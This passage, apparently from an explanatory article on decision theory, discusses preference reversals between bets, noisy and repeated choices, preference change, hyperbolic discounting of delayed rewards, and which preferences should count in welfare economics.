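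An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, buy that back for 400 and start again. Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this money pump, and two refused to change anything. The pump works only if people would also buy at their selling prices, which is doubtful. Students' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the average winnings, but the most that a different group would pay averaged 4 cents below. Reversals were less common in that second group, though 46 of its 66 members still made the predicted kind more often than the opposite kind.

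In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They used stronger incentives and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted and were, if anything, more common when subjects played for money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, even on bets that lose money on average. Collins and James (2015) note that James Cox and David Grether made reversals less common in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions.

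### Constructed preferences, biased prices or mistakes

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In their experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets, people priced the long shot higher more often when its prize was much larger than the safe bet's, but the difference in prizes did not affect their choices. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

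Many psychologists concluded that people have no ranking beforehand and construct one while answering, in a way that depends on the question. A more conservative explanation is that people do have a ranking, which their choices reflect more accurately than the prices they state. Or they may have a stable ranking and make random mistakes in both choosing and pricing. A fourth possibility is that their preferences form a cycle, in which they prefer the long shot to some sum of money, that sum to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot.

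Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested these explanations on 184 people. They asked each person to choose between a bet and various sure sums, four times for each sum, and estimated the sum that the person would choose over the bet half the time. The participants also stated each bet's value directly by moving a slider.

| | Long shot (25% chance of £50) | Safe bet (80% chance of £12) |
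|---|---|---|
| Average value inferred from choices | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Average stated value | £18.32 | £8.87 |

Using the values inferred from choices, 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction, compared with 118 people using the stated values, 117 of them in the usual direction. Circular preferences therefore explain little of the effect, because they would also have appeared in the choices. Most of it comes from people stating high values for the long shot. 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most they could win from the safe bet, but chose the safe bet all eight times.

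Random mistakes can't easily explain that. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already rejected a simple version of that explanation, in which a proportion *p* of people truly prefer the safe bet and everyone makes mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit their first experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be about 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that if mistakes vary from person to person, a group's choices and valuations can differ even when everyone has stable preferences. Suppose that half a group prefers a sure sum to a gamble, the other half prefers the gamble, and they answer as follows.

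| | Choose the sure sum | Value the gamble below the sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| Those who prefer the sure sum | 95% | 55% |
| Those who prefer the gamble | 45% | 5% |
| Everyone | 70% | 30% |

Each person is more likely than not to answer in line with their own preference in both tasks, yet the group seems to favour the sure sum when choosing and the gamble when valuing. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 747 experiments and found that 80–90% were statistically compatible with stable preferences, even under fairly strict assumptions about people's mistakes.

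But that test is easy to pass. A stricter test, which links each person's choices to the same person's valuations, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 data sets. It assumes that tastes and mistakes follow normal distributions, so the rejections may be due to that assumption rather than to unstable preferences. The differences between choices and valuations also had no general direction, since people seemed more cautious when choosing in about half the data sets and more cautious when valuing in the other half.

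The usual preference reversal can disappear when people value bets in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, studied safe bets, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, and long shots, such as a 21% chance of $21.25. In direct choices most people took the safe bets, but those who priced the bets in money gave the long shots higher prices on average. Others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet, and they valued the safe bets more highly, in agreement with the choices.

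Shubatt and Yang explain both results by assuming that people have a single ranking of the bets but find some comparisons difficult. People unsure how a bet compares with the prices on a list tend to answer near the middle of the list. A long shot is hard to compare with sure sums, so people price it too high in money. A 94% chance of $4.75 is hard to compare with chances of $24, so people price it too high in that unit. This explains well why the reversal depends on the unit. But it also implies that pricing in chances is biased towards the safe bets, so its agreement with people's choices doesn't prove that the choices reveal the true ranking.

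Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either choices or stated values the true preference. People who stated a high value for one long shot nearly always stated a high value for another (the rank correlation was 0.915), but their stated value for a long shot was only weakly related to the value inferred from their choices (0.165). Stated values therefore follow a consistent pattern of their own. Researchers who think stated values are biased would call this pattern a consistent bias, while those who think preferences are constructed would call it a second set of preferences. It isn't clear that any experiment of this kind could decide between these views.

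### Giving different answers to the same question

People also choose differently when offered the same choice again. In an experiment reported in 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize, whose size varied. One person never accepted when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted more often as the prize increased, from 7% of the time to 93%.

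Shubatt and Yang measured how often people reverse a repeated choice, in data that include over a million choices between lotteries. For lotteries, the rate ranged from 16% in the easiest comparisons to nearly 30% in the hardest. For phone plans and for payments at different dates, the rate was about 5% when one option was better in nearly every respect and at least four times as high when the options involved the hardest tradeoffs.

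Such reversals don't always mean that a preference is unsettled. The people choosing phone plans all had the same clear goal, to find the cheapest plan for an imaginary customer, and still contradicted themselves. With lotteries nobody sets the goal, so the reversals alone don't show whether a person misjudged which lottery they preferred or had no settled preference.

Preferences are probably settled to different degrees. Almost everyone prefers a larger sum to a smaller one, but a 25% chance of £50 may have no exact value to someone asked to price it. In 1986 MacCrimmon and Smith used this vagueness to explain preference reversal. Nobody could sensibly price the safe bet above £12, but people could price the long shot anywhere up to £50 without making an obvious mistake, so those who are unsure have more room to name a high price for it. On this account, preferential gaps partly cause preference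 reversal.

### New information and new preferences

A person can also rank options differently at different times. Suppose cycling is worth 10 to Ana on a dry morning and 2 on a wet one, and the tram is worth 6 either way. If she thinks there is an 80% chance of dry weather, cycling is worth 8.4 on average, so she prefers it. If she then sees that it is raining, she prefers the tram. The new information changes her ranking, but not her conditional preferences, which rank the options supposing that it is dry or supposing that it is wet.

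This gives a test for a real change of preference. If Ana learns only that it is raining, her new ranking of the bicycle and the tram should match her old ranking of "bicycle in the rain" and "tram in the rain". In Jeffrey's theory, this follows from the usual rule for updating probabilities. If the rankings differ, something other than information has changed her preferences.

The test is hard to apply when people had no clear conditional preferences beforehand, or when an experience changes their tastes as well as informing them. In 2007 Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents objected, but most approved after the closure. They may have feared that shops would close and then learned that they didn't, which would leave their old preferences intact. Their old preferences would not be intact if they came to enjoy walking more, or if they simply preferred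 whatever arrangement was in place.

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should explain such changes by prices and incomes, and treat tastes as stable and much the same for everyone. They relied on the household production functions mentioned earlier, counting time as an input alongside goods. If someone listens to more classical music every year, Stigler and Becker would say that listening has made the person better at appreciating it. Suppose an hour gives a beginner one unit of musical enjoyment and an experienced listener three. A unit then takes the experienced listener 20 minutes instead of 60. The person listens more because the price of musical enjoyment, measured in time, has fallen, while the taste for it has stayed the same.

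This is useful advice for economists, because "their tastes changed" can explain anything, and looking for a change in costs often turns up a better explanation. But finding such an explanation is weak evidence that tastes don't change. Nobody sells units of musical enjoyment, so an economist who infers their price from how much people listen can always find a price that fits. The method resembles the redescriptions that removed every circle from Herb's preferences. It is more informative if economists can measure the listener's skill separately, perhaps by testing whether listeners recognise a theme when it returns. Even then, "the listener has become better at enjoying music" may be just another way to describe a new taste.

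### One apple today or two tomorrow

Suppose someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. In both cases, the choice is whether to wait an extra day for a second apple.

This pattern is inconsistent with the standard theory of time preference, which multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, for each day of delay. Let *u*(1) and *u*(2) be the values of one and two apples eaten immediately.

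- One today over two tomorrow requires *u*(1) > *δu*(2).
- Two in 51 days over one in 50 requires *δ*⁵¹*u*(2) > *δ*⁵⁰*u*(1). Dividing by *δ*⁵⁰ gives *δu*(2) > *u*(1), which contradicts the first condition.

Suppose instead that the person divides a reward's value by 1 + 2*d*, where *d* is the delay in days, and that each apple is worth 1.

| | One apple | Two apples a day later |
|---|---|---|
| First apple today | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
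| First apple in 50 days | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 | 2/103 ≈ 0.0194 |

This rule, a form of hyperbolic discounting, produces both preferences. The first day of delay cuts an apple's value by two thirds, while the fifty-first cuts it by only about 2%.

If the person keeps using the rule, they will change their mind. Today they would rather have two apples on day 51 than one on day 50, but on day 50 they will prefer the one apple. Their ranking of the two options reverses, although they have learned nothing new and their attitude to delay has not changed. This counts as a change of preference if we describe the options by date, but not if we describe them by delay. Either way, someone who foresees the reversal has a reason to commit to the two apples in advance.

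The two answers today don't prove that this will happen. The person may be hungry now and expect not to be hungry in 50 days. Or they may doubt that whoever promises apples for later will remember, which would make today's apple the only certain one.

The way researchers measure discounting can also exaggerate the pattern. When people state the sum today that they value as much as a later payment, the sums usually fall quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. When Shubatt and Yang instead asked some people how long a delay would make a larger payment only as good as a given sum today, the pattern reversed. They attribute both results to people's tendency to answer towards the middle of a list, as with the bets. They don't claim that this explains all hyperbolic discounting, and direct choices like the one between apples may still reveal it.

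### Which preferences count for welfare

Economists often judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer. If people's preferences depend on the context, or on the policy itself, economists need some way to decide which preferences count.

Suppose Omar takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. The manager can't arrange the counter to suit Omar's preference, because his preference depends on the arrangement. A common solution is to assume that Omar has a true preference that doesn't depend on the display, and that his choices reflect this preference plus a bias. If economists can estimate the bias, they can subtract it. For example, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001 to describe a person's choices with prospect theory, remove the probability distortions and the extra weight on losses, and advise the person using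 the utility function that remains.

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach for treating a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. They argued that psychologists have found no such inner agent. They imagined a cafeteria customer with perfect information, attention and self-control. He might still want the cake more when it is at the front, and no rule of reasoning determines how much he ought to want it.

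The criticism is strong against attempts to remove a bias from people's tastes, but weaker where people are mistaken about the facts. If Omar picks a box because he thinks it contains an apple, but it contains a kiwi, we can say he chose wrongly without supposing that he has an inner agent. Preference reversals are a harder case, because economists who treat choices as true preferences and the prices people state as biased need a reason for doing so, which the experiments don't provide.

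Several writers have tried to select among a person's preferences without assuming an inner agent. Beck (2023) proposes favoring the preference that fits better with the person's other attitudes. If Omar is training for a marathon and regrets eating the cake, his preference for fruit fits better. Mark Fabian and Malte Dold (2025) prioritize preferences that express values the person has made their own, such as wanting to walk more. These proposals can lead to different conclusions. If someone constantly talks about walking more but never does, dropping the goal may be the easiest way to make their attitudes coherent.

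Both proposals work best when the policy is small. Moving the cake is unlikely to change Omar's wish to run a marathon. But closing a city centre to cars may change how much people enjoy being outdoors, how they feel about a slow journey to work and what they value in a city. If it does, the attitudes that were supposed to determine which preference counts also depend on the policy.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. They discard choices based on mistaken information and accept that the remaining choices may conflict. In an example of Bernheim's, a man would sell a standing-room football ticket for €20 when thinking about work and for €30 when thinking about the fun of the match, but would demand €100 if he mistook it for a seat. The method discards the €100 figure and concludes that the ticket is worth between €20 and €30 to him. Giving him a ticket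 that costs €10 would therefore clearly be worthwhile. One can go further and treat the range as his actual preference, which is then imprecise rather than changing with the context.

The range is often too wide to be useful. For someone with the average answers in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the long shot is worth between £6.55 and £18.32 and the safe bet between £8.18 and £8.87, so the ranges don't determine which bet is better for them. Or suppose the government considers requiring an efficient appliance that gives its owner an even chance of saving €1,500 or losing €1,000. The appliance is worth €250 on average if losses matter as much as gains, but −€250 if they matter twice as much. The requirement might itself change how people weigh losses, by making the appliance the normal thing to own.

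Economists who think preferences are only evidence of what is good for people can look for other evidence in such cases. In Ljubljana, for example, they could consider the fall in noise and pollution as well as what residents preferred before and after the closure. But they would have to decide how much a quieter street is worth to people whose own answers differ, which is the kind of judgement welfare economists hoped to avoid by relying on preferences.
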